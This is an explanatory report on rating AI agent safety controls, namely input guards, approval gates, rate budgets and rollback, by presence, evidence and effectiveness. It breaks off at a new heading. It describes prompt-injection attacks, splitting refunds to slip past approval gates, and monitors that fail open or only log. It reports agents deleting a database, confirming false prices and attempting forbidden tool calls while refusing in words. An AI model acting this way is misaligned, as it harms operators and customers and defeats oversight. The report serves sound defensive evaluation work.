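# Rating the safety controls of AI agents: input guards, approval gates, rate budgets, rollback, and the difference between claimed and tested

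## What an AI agent's controls are and what a rating of them records

An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to choose and carry out actions through software tools over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Because an agent can delete a file or send money on its own, its operators add controls, which are mechanisms that make harmful actions less likely, smaller or easier to repair. Four controls recur in the guidance on agents. An input guard checks what the agent reads. An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person allows or refuses it. A rate budget limits how much the agent can do in a given period. Rollback returns the affected systems to an earlier state or compensates for what can't be undone. A rating of a control records whether it exists, how anyone knows, and how well it works.

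### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) names three further components of an agent: instructions, which define its role and limits; memory, which carries information from one step or session to the next; and tools, the programs that let it query a database, edit a file or send an email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the tool and supplies its inputs, such as an order number and an amount. Software around the model, known as the harness, reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The tool needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that a database or payment service accepts. These set an outer limit on what the agent can do, whatever the model writes.

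Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which an agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. The loop lets an agent try a different route when one fails, so its operator cannot list in advance everything it will do.

An invented shop has a customer-service agent that reads customers' emails and can pay refunds of up to $100 each. All numbers about the shop, here and later, are illustrative. The agent has tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and sending replies. On a normal day it reads 500 emails and pays about 30 refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the model calls the order tool, which returns a record of a $38 kettle delivered four days ago. The model compares the record with the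 shop's refund policy, calls the refund tool for $38 and sends a reply once the payment service confirms. The $100 limit is set in the credentials, so the payment service rejects anything larger.

Now suppose an email contains, below the complaint, a sentence stating that the shop has approved a $100 refund for this customer and that the agent must pay it at once. The shop's instructions and the customer's email both reach the model as text, so the model may treat the planted sentence as an instruction. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompt leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An agent can also pay the wrong refund without an attacker, because the model misreads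 the policy or the order tool returns the wrong record.

A control can stop such a payment because the model only proposes it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, places the decision in ordinary program code outside the model. That code classifies every proposed action as authorised, needing approval or denied, and it must work even when the model has followed an instruction planted in an email. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids refunds without a matching order is weaker because it works only if the model follows it.

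### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

Chatbots that only talk can cause losses too. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy, and in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held it liable and ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a smaller case from July 2026, in which a toilet-paper company suspended its AI agent. A typo in an email had made a price rise look like more than a doubling, and the agent confirmed the mistaken increase when a customer asked about it.

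In both cases the error passed through a person, who could have doubted the answer or asked someone else. An agent's wrong action takes effect as soon as the tool runs. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026). A person reading the log would have been too slow to stop the deletion, so any control that could stop it had to be in place before it began.

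The boundary is less sharp than these cases suggest, because sending an email is itself a tool call. Besides wrongly paying out $100, the refund agent can promise a customer $100 that the shop does not owe. A control that checks only the refund tool would miss that promise, and after the Air Canada ruling, a shop in British Columbia might have to honour it.

### Four controls, by where they act

An input guard acts before the model decides. In the shop, it is a filter that scans each incoming email and blocks it, flags it or isolates the suspicious part. It can reduce prompt injection, but it doesn't stop errors that begin inside the model, and an attacker can reword an email until it passes. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* lists this as a common weakness, because a guard trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones.

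The approval gate comes later, after the model proposes an action and before the tool runs. At the shop, any refund above $50 waits for a member of staff. The gate applies whether a hostile email or a plain mistake led to the proposal, so it covers more than the guard does. Its effectiveness depends on the rule that decides which actions wait and on how carefully the reviewer checks them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that someone can steer an agent past an approval point through a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, someone could get $100 from the shop without approval by having the agent issue two $50 refunds.

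A rate budget limits how many times the agent can take an action in a given period. The shop allows 40 refunds a day, ten more than it normally pays, and its software refuses any more. The budget doesn't assess individual refunds, so it lets the first 40 hostile ones through and, on a busy day, turns away honest customers. But it limits the loss, even if nobody foresaw the kind of attack.

Rollback acts after the harm has happened. The shop can cancel a refund that the bank has not yet settled, but it can only compensate for one that has settled, for instance by billing the customer. It cannot unsend an email.

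Reid and colleagues separate prevention controls, which act before a failure occurs, from recovery controls, which detect a failure already under way and limit its consequences. The input guard and the approval gate are prevention controls, and rollback is a recovery control. The rate budget has features of both, because it prevents a loss each time it blocks a refund but starts blocking only after the trouble has gone on for a while. Khoo and colleagues make a related distinction between controls that make a failure less likely and controls that reduce its impact, and the rate budget clearly belongs to the second group.

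The argument for putting prevention first is that some harm is permanent. If an agent emails customers' addresses to a stranger, for example, the disclosure can't be undone. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives this as a reason to intervene before an action runs. But every preventive control lets something through, so *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agent systems that combine permission and budget checks before an action with validation and rollback after it.

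Agents have other controls besides these four, and in some deployments the others matter more. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* warns that filtering at run time can rarely make an agent safe if its operator has given it broad access to tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sketch a case close to the shop's, in which an organisation connects another company's scheduling component to its support agent and gives the component wide access without a proper review. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A filter on customers' emails would not detect this attack, but tighter permissions would have stopped much of it. In the shop, the $100 limit in the credentials similarly backs up all four controls.

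Published schemes describe the same controls, but none of those cited here uses exactly this report's four terms, which serve as common headings for theirs. GovTech Singapore has "input guardrails", and Google's security framework for AI has "Input Validation and Sanitization". Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists a "Human Approval Gate for Sensitive Actions" and a "Rate and Scope Limiter". The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval checkpoints, rate-limit components and rollback mechanisms. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's standard, lists rollback alongside kill switches, which halt an agent entirely. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) groups approval gates, budget control and rollback under "governance".

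### The three questions of a rating

Presence is whether a control exists and is switched on in the deployment under review. A filter that the supplier sells and the shop never enabled is absent, however well it did in the supplier's tests. The verification state is how the rater knows, on a scale that runs from claimed through configured and tested to independently tested. Effectiveness is the share of the relevant harm that the control prevents or repairs under stated conditions. A record for the refund agent might look like this:

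| Control | Presence | Verification state | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard: filter on incoming emails | Present | Tested by the shop | Low: blocked 12 of 40 planted emails (30%) |
| Approval gate: staff decide on refunds above $50 | Present | Configured: the rule is in the settings | Not known |
| Rate budget: 40 refunds a day | Present | Independently tested | High: of 500 refunds of $50 requested in one day, 460 refused (92%) |
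| Rollback: cancelling refunds within 24 hours | Present | Claimed by the payment service | High if true: 95% of the money recovered |

A single column of ticks would make these four rows identical. A single score would hide how much the evidence behind the two high figures differs. An outside tester watched the budget block refunds, but nobody at the shop has ever tried to cancel a refund. The questions are not strictly independent, since an absent control prevents nothing and nobody can test it. But when a control is present, the answer to one question does not settle the others.

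Practitioners have run into these combinations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) holds that a gate is a control only if the reviewer's decision is enforced, so that a refusal changes what the system can do next. The author audited their own approval queue by this standard and found that it was present but useless as a control. A working check can also stop working over time. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with automated checks on an agent's work rather than human approval, describes checks that still run but no longer constrain anything because the files they inspect have changed shape. A rating therefore needs a date and a version number.

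The same work shows how much a test result depends on the test. In one set of trials, its checks let through none of the faulty work. The same checks, unchanged, then let through 14 of 60 cases (23.3%) from a different family of faults, which the earlier trials could not have contained. Both figures are correct for their own conditions, but a record that gave only "tested, no failures" would have misled its reader. Such a phrase can also blur two facts that *guardscope* (2026), a tool for measuring controls on running agents, separates. It records which of the agent's executed actions the control actually evaluated, and after a denial it looks in the operating system for traces of the action to see whether the denial held.

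Earlier work has separated the strength of a control from the strength of the evidence for it. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates 40 capabilities of an agent from 0 to 3 and grades the evidence for each rating separately. It cites the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, whose assurance levels measure the rigour of an evaluation independently of the security functions the product claims. It also notes that agent benchmarks rarely distinguish whether an agent has controls that would contain an attack from whether the attack succeeded. The distinction matters because an attack can fail on an agent with no controls, by luck or because the model happened to ignore it.

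### Inherent and residual risk

Operators want ratings to help them decide whether an agent is safe enough to run. Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for controls, and residual risk is what remains after. Khoo and colleagues expect residual risk to be significant even when an organisation has several controls in place, and they ask it to add further measures if that risk is more than it can accept.

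On a very bad day, an attacker might send the refund agent 500 hostile emails, each of which would draw a $100 refund without any controls. The inherent loss is $50,000. The input guard blocks 30% of them, but the remaining 350 are far more than the attacker needs to use up the rate budget, so the guard saves nothing that day. The rate budget cuts the loss to $4,000. If the approval gate works and staff refuse every hostile request above $50, the attacker has to settle for $50 refunds, and the loss halves to $2,000. If rollback then recovers 95% of that, $100 remains. The shop's expected loss for the day is therefore $100 if it believes its whole record, but $4,000 if it counts only the controls that someone has tested.

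## Verification states, from a claim to an independent test

The shop's two estimates, $100 and $4,000, are for the same four controls on the same day. They differ only in how much evidence the shop requires before it counts a control. A control moves up the scale of verification states when someone produces new evidence about it, even if the control itself hasn't changed.

### Claims and settings

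A control is in the lowest state, claimed, when its developer or operator says it exists, in a sales page, a policy or a ticked box, and nobody checks. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire for security staff, relies entirely on such claims. Its seven questions include whether the agent checks incoming requests for attacks and whether users can oversee actions that involve critical systems. It then produces a report that sorts the seven measures into those in place and those that need consideration. Google does not collect the answers, so it cannot check them, and it offers the questionnaire only as a way to start conversations and guide further research.

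A shop that copied the result into its risk estimate would be basing that estimate on its own beliefs. The person who answers may remember a setting that a colleague has since changed, or may be thinking of the supplier's product rather than the shop's installation of it. The last of the seven questions is whether the operator has tested the agent against prompt injection. A yes is still a claim, because it leaves out how many attacks the operator tried and how many succeeded.

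A control reaches the configured state when someone finds it in the code or settings of the deployed version. For the shop's approval gate, an employee would open the live settings and find the rule that holds refunds above $50. This check catches the filter that the shop bought and never switched on, but it does not show that a rule works. If the software stores the limit in cents and the refund in dollars, it compares 60 with 5,000 and lets a $60 refund through without approval. Naik and colleagues describe an approval step that is in the code but switched off by a setting in production. Someone who read only the published code would miss that, so the configured state requires checking the settings of the running version.

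### Tests, and who runs them

A control is tested once someone has seen it work in recorded runs that tried to make it fail. The shop's staff might have the agent request refunds of $51 and $100, then two of $50 on the same order, and record which requests waited for approval. This would expose the mistake with the cents, but it wouldn't show what happens under conditions the tester didn't choose. Developers who choose the attacks can easily pick those they had in mind when they built the control.

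An independent test removes that weakness, because the tester neither built nor operates the agent. Independence does not make the test harder, though. An outside firm that tries ten simple attacks may learn less than an in-house team that tries a thousand difficult ones, so readers of the record need to know the size of the test as well as who ran it.

Auditors of ordinary computer systems made similar distinctions long before there were AI agents. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three methods. Assessors can examine documents, settings or records, interview the people responsible, or test a mechanism or activity by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. For example, to assess a rule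 that restricts powerful accounts to certain staff, they can read the access policy and configuration settings, interview administrators and test the mechanism that enforces the restriction. The procedures derive from SP 800-53A, NIST's general guide to assessing controls, now in its 2022 edition (NIST, 2022).

These methods correspond only loosely to the four states. An interview or a reading of a policy produces a claim, while reading the settings shows that a control is configured. A test in NIST's sense need not be independent, since Ross and Pillitteri allow developers, owners and an organisation's own security staff to act as assessors. They also give each method two attributes, depth (how rigorous the assessment is) and coverage (how broad it is).

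Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the purpose of an assessment is to find out whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". This comes close to combining presence and effectiveness in one question, with the choice of assessment method serving as the verification state. But the finding in Ross and Pillitteri's procedures has only two values, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", so it does not record what share of the harm a control prevents. The second value may mean that the assessor found a fault or could not get enough information to decide. An operator needs to know which it was to decide whether to repair the control or gather more evidence about it.

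Auditors also distinguish the design of a control from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would prevent the harm when it runs as described, and it operates effectively if it ran that way throughout a given period. In SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about the controls of service companies, a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly several months. The shop's gate is well designed if holding refunds above $50 could stop the fraud, and it has operated effectively since March if every refund above $50 was held. A tester who sends hostile requests for an afternoon can't establish that the gate operated effectively, because staff may have switched it off during a busy week and back on before the tester arrived.

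*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), a draft standard from the company Certisyn, applies the idea of an evidence period to AI. Its three levels, Documented, Operational and Adversarial-ready, require at least three, six and twelve consecutive months of evidence, respectively. An organisation's overall level is normally its lowest across eight areas, so good logging cannot make up for poor access control. The standard rates how an organisation governs its AI systems, which is much broader than whether one agent's approval gate holds.

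### How AgentStripes combines a rating with its evidence

AgentStripes, which Naik and colleagues published in October 2026, rates a single agent's capabilities separately from the evidence for them. It assesses one released version of the agent and gives it 0 to 7 "stripes". Its 40 capabilities include some similar to the four controls: keeping untrusted input apart from instructions, holding consequential actions for approval or otherwise constraining them, limiting the steps, time or spending of a run, and undoing actions. Each capability gets a rating of 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). Each rating also has an evidence level, which carries a credit.

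| Evidence level | Source of the evidence | Credit | Nearest verification state |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Assessment not possible | 0 | None |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | Claimed |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | Configured |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 | Tested |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can re-run | 0.95 | Tested |
| E5a | Runs in the assessor's own test environment | 1.00 | Tested; independently tested if the assessor does not operate the agent |
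| E5b | Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | Independently tested |

The match at E2 is loose because the code in a public release does not show the settings of a given deployment. E5a and E5b receive the same credit because the credit measures how strongly someone checked the capability, not who checked it. Code evidence earns 0.90 for three capabilities that no run could demonstrate, such as pinning the versions of the software an agent depends on.

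The credit for capability *i* is

c_i = (r_i / 3) × e_i

where r_i is the rating and e_i is the evidence credit. The score of the whole release is a weighted average on a scale of 100:

S = 100 × Σ(w_i × c_i) / Σ(w_i)

The weight w_i is 3, 2 or 1 for capabilities of high, medium or low severity, and every 12.5 points add one stripe, up to seven. An adequate approval gate that the assessor finds in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. If the developer then demonstrates the unchanged gate in runs, its score rises to 2/3 × 0.85 = 0.57. A strong gate that exists only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, more than the adequate gate found in the code. Naik and colleagues recognise this side effect of multiplying the rating by the evidence level, and they report both separately beside the score.

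An average can also hide a dangerous gap in one area behind good work in another. AgentStripes therefore caps a release's level with three "gates", which are unrelated to approval gates. The basics gate holds a release at zero stripes if its purpose, run instructions, tool descriptions or protection of passwords and keys is rated below 1. The safety gate holds it at one stripe if any of six safety capabilities is rated below 2: limits on a run, visible failures, separation of untrusted input, control of consequential actions, protection of secrets and, for agents that run generated code, isolation of that code.

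The demonstration gate limits a release's stripes according to the weakest evidence for any of the safety behaviours, which are the same six except for the protection of secrets. A release can earn at most two stripes unless the developer has shown all of these behaviours in runs (E3). The limit is four stripes if the weakest evidence is E3, and six if it is E4 or E5a. The seventh stripe requires independent tests of all these behaviours.

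Suppose only three capabilities counted, all of high severity. The run limit is strong and independently tested (1.00), the approval gate is adequate and found in the code (0.47), and input separation is basic and demonstrated in the developer's runs (0.28). The score is 58, enough for four stripes, but the safety gate limits the release to one because input separation is rated 1. If the developer raised that rating to 2, the release could get only two stripes until someone demonstrated the approval gate in runs.

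Rollback counts for much less in the scheme. Naik and colleagues class the ability to undo actions as an emerging practice, which counts only when it raises the score. No gate depends on it, so a release whose actions nobody can reverse could in principle reach seven stripes.

The rating can be at most 1 if the release does not enable a safeguard that its framework (a ready-made kit for building agents) offers, or if a rule exists only in the agent's prompt. A safeguard left off does nothing for anyone who installs the release as it comes, and a rule in the prompt works only as long as the model follows it. Since the safety gate requires a 2, a release that relies on either for a safety capability cannot get past one stripe. This cap treats an absent safeguard the same as a probably weak one, though an operator would fix them in different ways.

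Naik and colleagues set minimum conditions for evidence from runs. The tester repeats every scenario at least five times, and the control must pass every time. Tests of untrusted input must include at least 20 injection attacks from a published collection that the developer has not seen, and none may trigger a consequential action. Because developers could invent their own run records, the assessor ties the records to the exact code version and reruns a random sample where possible. Records that fail these checks count only as documentation.

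### The trial on 30 public agents

Naik and colleagues applied AgentStripes to 30 public repositories (online folders of source code), each with at least 500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. They based the levels on code and documentation alone, so the evidence could not exceed E2 and no release could earn more than two stripes. For each repository, three language-model judges read a dossier of up to 90,000 characters. The median dossier included 11 files, while the median agent folder held more than 130. A program then found 99% of the judges' quotations in the files, but nobody has measured whether the quoted passages support the ratings.

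Eighteen releases received a definite level, 17 of them at one stripe and one at two. The other 12 remained undecided, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. In every undecided case, the judges' dossier omitted relevant material from the release, such as the file that sets the step limit. AgentStripes reports a range for these releases, which avoids the ambiguity in NIST's "other than satisfied".

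The most common shortfalls in the safety capabilities were in isolating generated code (16 repositories) and controlling consequential actions (15). Six of the seven frameworks in the sample failed the safety gate. Three of the six failed only because a safeguard they provide is off by default: approval in LangGraph, a step limit in Agno and isolated code execution in OpenAI's agent kit for Python. Whether a framework deserves credit for a safeguard its users can switch on is debatable, but a company that deploys one can check its own settings.

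Naik and colleagues added the "at most 1" rule after the judging, so these results do not test it, and the ratings of optional safeguards reflect the judges' own interpretation.

Even these low levels depended heavily on documentation. Of the 22 releases that passed the basics gate, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. When Naik and colleagues recalculated the results and required code evidence for every gate capability except the documented purpose, 12 levels changed and no release kept two stripes. They plan to require this evidence in the next version of the method.

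The reliability results affect how much anyone can trust the configured state. When a new panel of judges read the same dossiers, it reached the same level for 27 of the 30 repositories. In another comparison, of 22 repositories, a different panel read dossiers that were also mostly different, and the levels matched for only 11, no better than chance. The ratings still mostly agreed, but the levels differed because one panel rated a capability that a gate depends on and the other left it unrated. Two assessors of the same agent's code can therefore disagree about its controls simply because they opened different files.

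Some controls were also harder to judge than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the judges was 0.82 on whether a release fell short in controlling consequential actions, but only 0.42 on whether it fell short in separating untrusted input. Judges can look for a specific approval step in code, but they have to interpret much more to decide whether a program keeps hostile text away from the model's instructions. This is a reason to give code evidence less weight for input guards than for approval gates.

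The levels depend on credits, weights and thresholds that Naik and colleagues chose by their own judgement and that nobody has calibrated. In 2,000 random variations of the credits, weights and a few related settings, no variation changed more than one final level. The thresholds matter much more, since lowering the safety gate's requirement from 2 to 1 would change 13 of the 30 levels. The team also revised its software three times, and then its rules, after seeing results from the same repositories. Under the earlier rules, 26 releases were at one stripe and four at two. Under the later rules, counting each undecided release at the bottom of its range, nine are at zero, 20 at one and one at two.

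All five authors work at Algen.AI, and they designed the method and ran the trial themselves. They used no human raters, and all their judges were Claude models, which may share the same blind spots. They say their work does not support the claim that more stripes mean fewer failures. For now, the evidence ladder and the gates are worth adopting, but the levels are not a sound basis for choosing between agents.

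AgentStripes also does not answer all three questions of a rating separately. Its 0 to 3 scale combines whether a mechanism exists with how good it looks, and it does not include a measured share of harm prevented. Naik and colleagues reviewed other schemes, though they do not consider their search exhaustive. They found evidence-weighted scoring for agents only in two industry products, the Agent Maturity Compass and an AI security model from the training organisation SANS, and neither has peer-reviewed validation. A third scheme, a prototype from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades an agent's task performance, not its mechanisms. They found no scheme that records presence, verification state and measured effectiveness as separate values for each control.

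### When the verification level decides who approves

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that software act directly on verification levels, which in most schemes serve to inform human readers. The proposal applies to skills, the packages of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each skill would carry a signed list of the capabilities it uses and one of four levels: UNVERIFIED, DECLARED, TESTED or FORMAL. The level would determine when a person must approve an action that the software cannot undo by itself, such as sending an email or making a payment.

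Metere argues that if a person must approve every irreversible action, busy operators start to approve everything without looking, and the gate no longer works as a check. Verification is meant to limit requests to those that deserve attention.

If the shop loaded an UNVERIFIED refund skill, a member of staff would have to approve every payment. At DECLARED, someone the shop trusts has examined the skill and attests that it does only what its list states. Payments on the list then go ahead without staff approval, though the software still logs them. At TESTED, the skill has also passed runs with agents biased towards destructive actions, and the software keeps checking the log against real changes while the skill is in use. FORMAL would require a machine-checkable proof, which Metere calls aspirational.

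The schema makes its biggest change before any test, when it drops human approval for the listed actions at DECLARED based on the signer's professional reputation. This is more than a bare claim because the signer has read the skill, but nobody has seen it run. Metere also warns that a signature does not show how a skill behaves, which is in tension with letting an attestation replace human approval. A more cautious organization could keep the approvals until TESTED and accept more interruptions.

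To reach TESTED, a skill must pass a comparison between the log and the actual changes to the test files. Every change must match an action that the log shows as approved and executed, and every such action must match a real change. Metere tried the comparison in 27,000 simulated runs, some clean and some with a planted fault, such as a change that bypassed the gate. The comparison caught every fault and raised no false alarms. But the planted faults were of the four kinds that it catches by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

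The comparison covers only the type of action and its target. It would still find a match between the log and the world if the agent paid the right customer $100 instead of $38, and it would miss an agent that reads private data and leaks it without changing anything. The experiments did not follow skills in everyday use. Metere's company, Enclawed, develops the framework the proposal is built on.

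### Why a verification state lapses

A test result describes one version of an agent, with one model and one set of tools, on one date. Metere ties a test result to a digital fingerprint of the skill, so any edit to the skill voids the result. In AgentStripes, a result applies only to the exact code that the assessor examined and lapses with the next release. If evidence from a run depends on a model, it lapses when the connection to that model changes, and anyone who wants to reuse a result after twelve months must first reassess the agent. Hillier's draft requires a new entry whenever an organisation materially changes the model version or provider.

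Changing the model affects some controls more than others. The shop's filter lets through 28 of 40 planted emails, and how many of those lead to a wrong refund depends on how the model interprets them. The rate budget counts refunds in ordinary code, so the count is the same whichever model makes the requests. After changing models, the shop should therefore repeat its injection tests before it checks the counter, although a more capable model may find ways around the budget that the previous model never tried.

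The shop may not notice the change, because a provider can replace a model while keeping its name, as Naik and colleagues point out. Something similar happened in their own trial, where they called all the judges under a single name. The transcripts later showed that one version of Claude had written 87 of the 90 sets of answers and another version the remaining three. An operator can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, and recording that version with every test result.

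Changing an agent's tools can also leave a gap in testing. Suppose the shop gives its agent a new tool that issues store credit, while the approval gate still covers only the refund tool. The old test of the gate remains accurate for refunds, but nobody has tested the agent's new way to give away money. If another company runs one of the agent's tools, that company can add such a function without any change to the shop's code.

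When a control's test result lapses, the control is only claimed until someone finds it in the settings of the new version, which returns it to the configured state. This rule is strict for a team that releases new code every week, since most releases will not change the rate budget. Running the tests automatically with each release makes the rule practical. Without automatic tests, the shop's estimate for its very bad day, if it counts only tested controls, rises from $4,000 back to the full $50,000 each time it installs a new version.

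## What a test of a control has to show

Repeating a test with every release helps only if the test exercises the control. A common mistake is to test the model instead. Suppose the shop's staff send the agent 50 emails, each asking for a $60 refund that the shop does not owe, and the agent declines them all. Staff might then record that the approval gate passed, even though no refund request reached it and the result would have been the same with the gate switched off. SC Media, a trade publication for security staff, lists four faults in how organisations test AI systems, and one is checking how the model responds without checking what the software around it would permit.

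A better test assumes that the model cooperates with the attacker. The tester can send the refund call to the harness without using a model, or instruct the agent to request the $60. Either way, the gate passes only if the payment service pays nothing before a member of staff decides. In another article, SC Media describes an agent that passed its prompt injection tests although nobody had checked whether its search system kept classified files from unauthorised users. Both kinds of test can use the same hostile inputs, but to rate a control, the tester has to check whether that particular control held.

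### Refusals and tool calls

A written refusal is weak evidence even of the model's own behavior. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with mock tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, asking them for forbidden data, often in wording designed to get round their safety training. The study scored the final text and the tool calls separately. When the operator's standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, but in 211 of those runs (79%) it also attempted a forbidden call. The share was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

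*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on matched requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain some of this difference. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that seven open-weight models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made on harmful requests. The tool in that study only fetched a web page, so the calls did no damage, but a refund tool would have sent the money before the customer read the refusal.

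Counting forbidden calls can also mislead. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests under neutral instructions, Claude attempted no forbidden call in 80% of its runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tool in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of them. A tester who reports how many actions a control stopped should therefore also report how many reached it.

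*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that in 20% to 78% of task runs, agents without rules enforced in code, outside the model, broke requirements that code could have enforced. Adding those rules made the violations impossible by design, and the agents were no less useful. Enforcement in code covers only the requirements that someone wrote down, so a tester also has to look for harmful actions that no rule mentions.

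### Observing, enforcing and failing

Software can check every action without blocking any. Cartagena and Teixeira ran the same rules in two modes, one that only logged forbidden calls and one that blocked them, and compared both with runs that had no rules. Blocking did not measurably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. But it reduced how often personal data from such calls appeared in the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Counting only attempts would have missed this reduction.

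Commercial products offer the same choice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers set each rule for an agent's tool calls to ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. A LOG_ONLY rule evaluates every request and logs the result, but blocks nothing. This is a sensible way to try out a new rule, but a careless assessor could easily mistake the log for proof of enforcement. AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a similar setting for a whole gateway, the component through which an agent's calls pass. By that description, a gateway in log-only mode would let a call through even if the rule against it were active, so an assessor has to check both settings. In *CAVA*, a company paper on approving agents' actions, Wang (2026) asks vendors to disclose when their software can only observe.

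An enforcing control can also break. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes two outcomes when the checking software crashes or stops responding. A system that fails open lets actions continue unchecked, and one that fails closed halts them all. Testing a working gate would not show which applies at the shop, so a tester could switch off the approval software and then have the agent request $60.

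Software can fail in less obvious ways than crashing. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps sensitive data out of prompts to coding agents, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an unreadable or unrecognised answer, or cannot be reached. It does so because a leak is permanent, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. Testers should trigger each of these faults separately, since a program can handle one correctly and still let actions through when another occurs.

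Failing closed can cause problems. At the shop, customers would wait for refunds until someone repaired the gate, but a robot that halts in the middle of a task may cause an accident. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), another design for robots, therefore authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or returning to a safe position. All other actions need a working check, and the robot must never execute the model's raw command because the checking software has crashed.

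### Making a claim that records can settle

Deliberate trials show what a control does on the day of the test. Operators also make claims about ordinary use, such as that staff approve every large refund, and an auditor has to judge these from records. Before accepting a job, professional auditors ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts this step by requiring a claim about an agent to specify, before anyone reads a record, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for judging the claim.

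Zhao works through an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao constructed all the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method without testing it. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as follows:

| Element | Entry for the firm's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment |
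| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

A grant is a recorded permission issued by a separate system, the authorization server. The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

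The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if they show that all such emails were captured and followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao applies this rule to five states of the evidence.

In **State A**, only the settings are available. The agent's tool list allows it to email any domain, and the settings include an approval step. This is the configured state. The settings contain no emails, so they can't show whether the claim about March is true.

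**State B: three matching records.** The agent's log lists a grant for one email. The authorization server logged a user's approval of that grant, for the same recipient and attachment, at 10:02:11. The mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, and the attachment's digital fingerprint matches. This email complied with the policy, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March to support the claim.

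**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's name, but the agent's log lists no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant that covers it. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month, but it does not prove that the user did not mean to send the document. According to a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", because the agent's own software recorded the click.

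**State D (lost record).** The agent's log lists no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Someone may have approved the email, so the auditor records the verdict as undecidable, not as a violation, and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault.

In State E, the agent's validly signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it outside its logged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict for that email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's record of which program connected, shows who sent it.

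### What agents add to an ordinary audit

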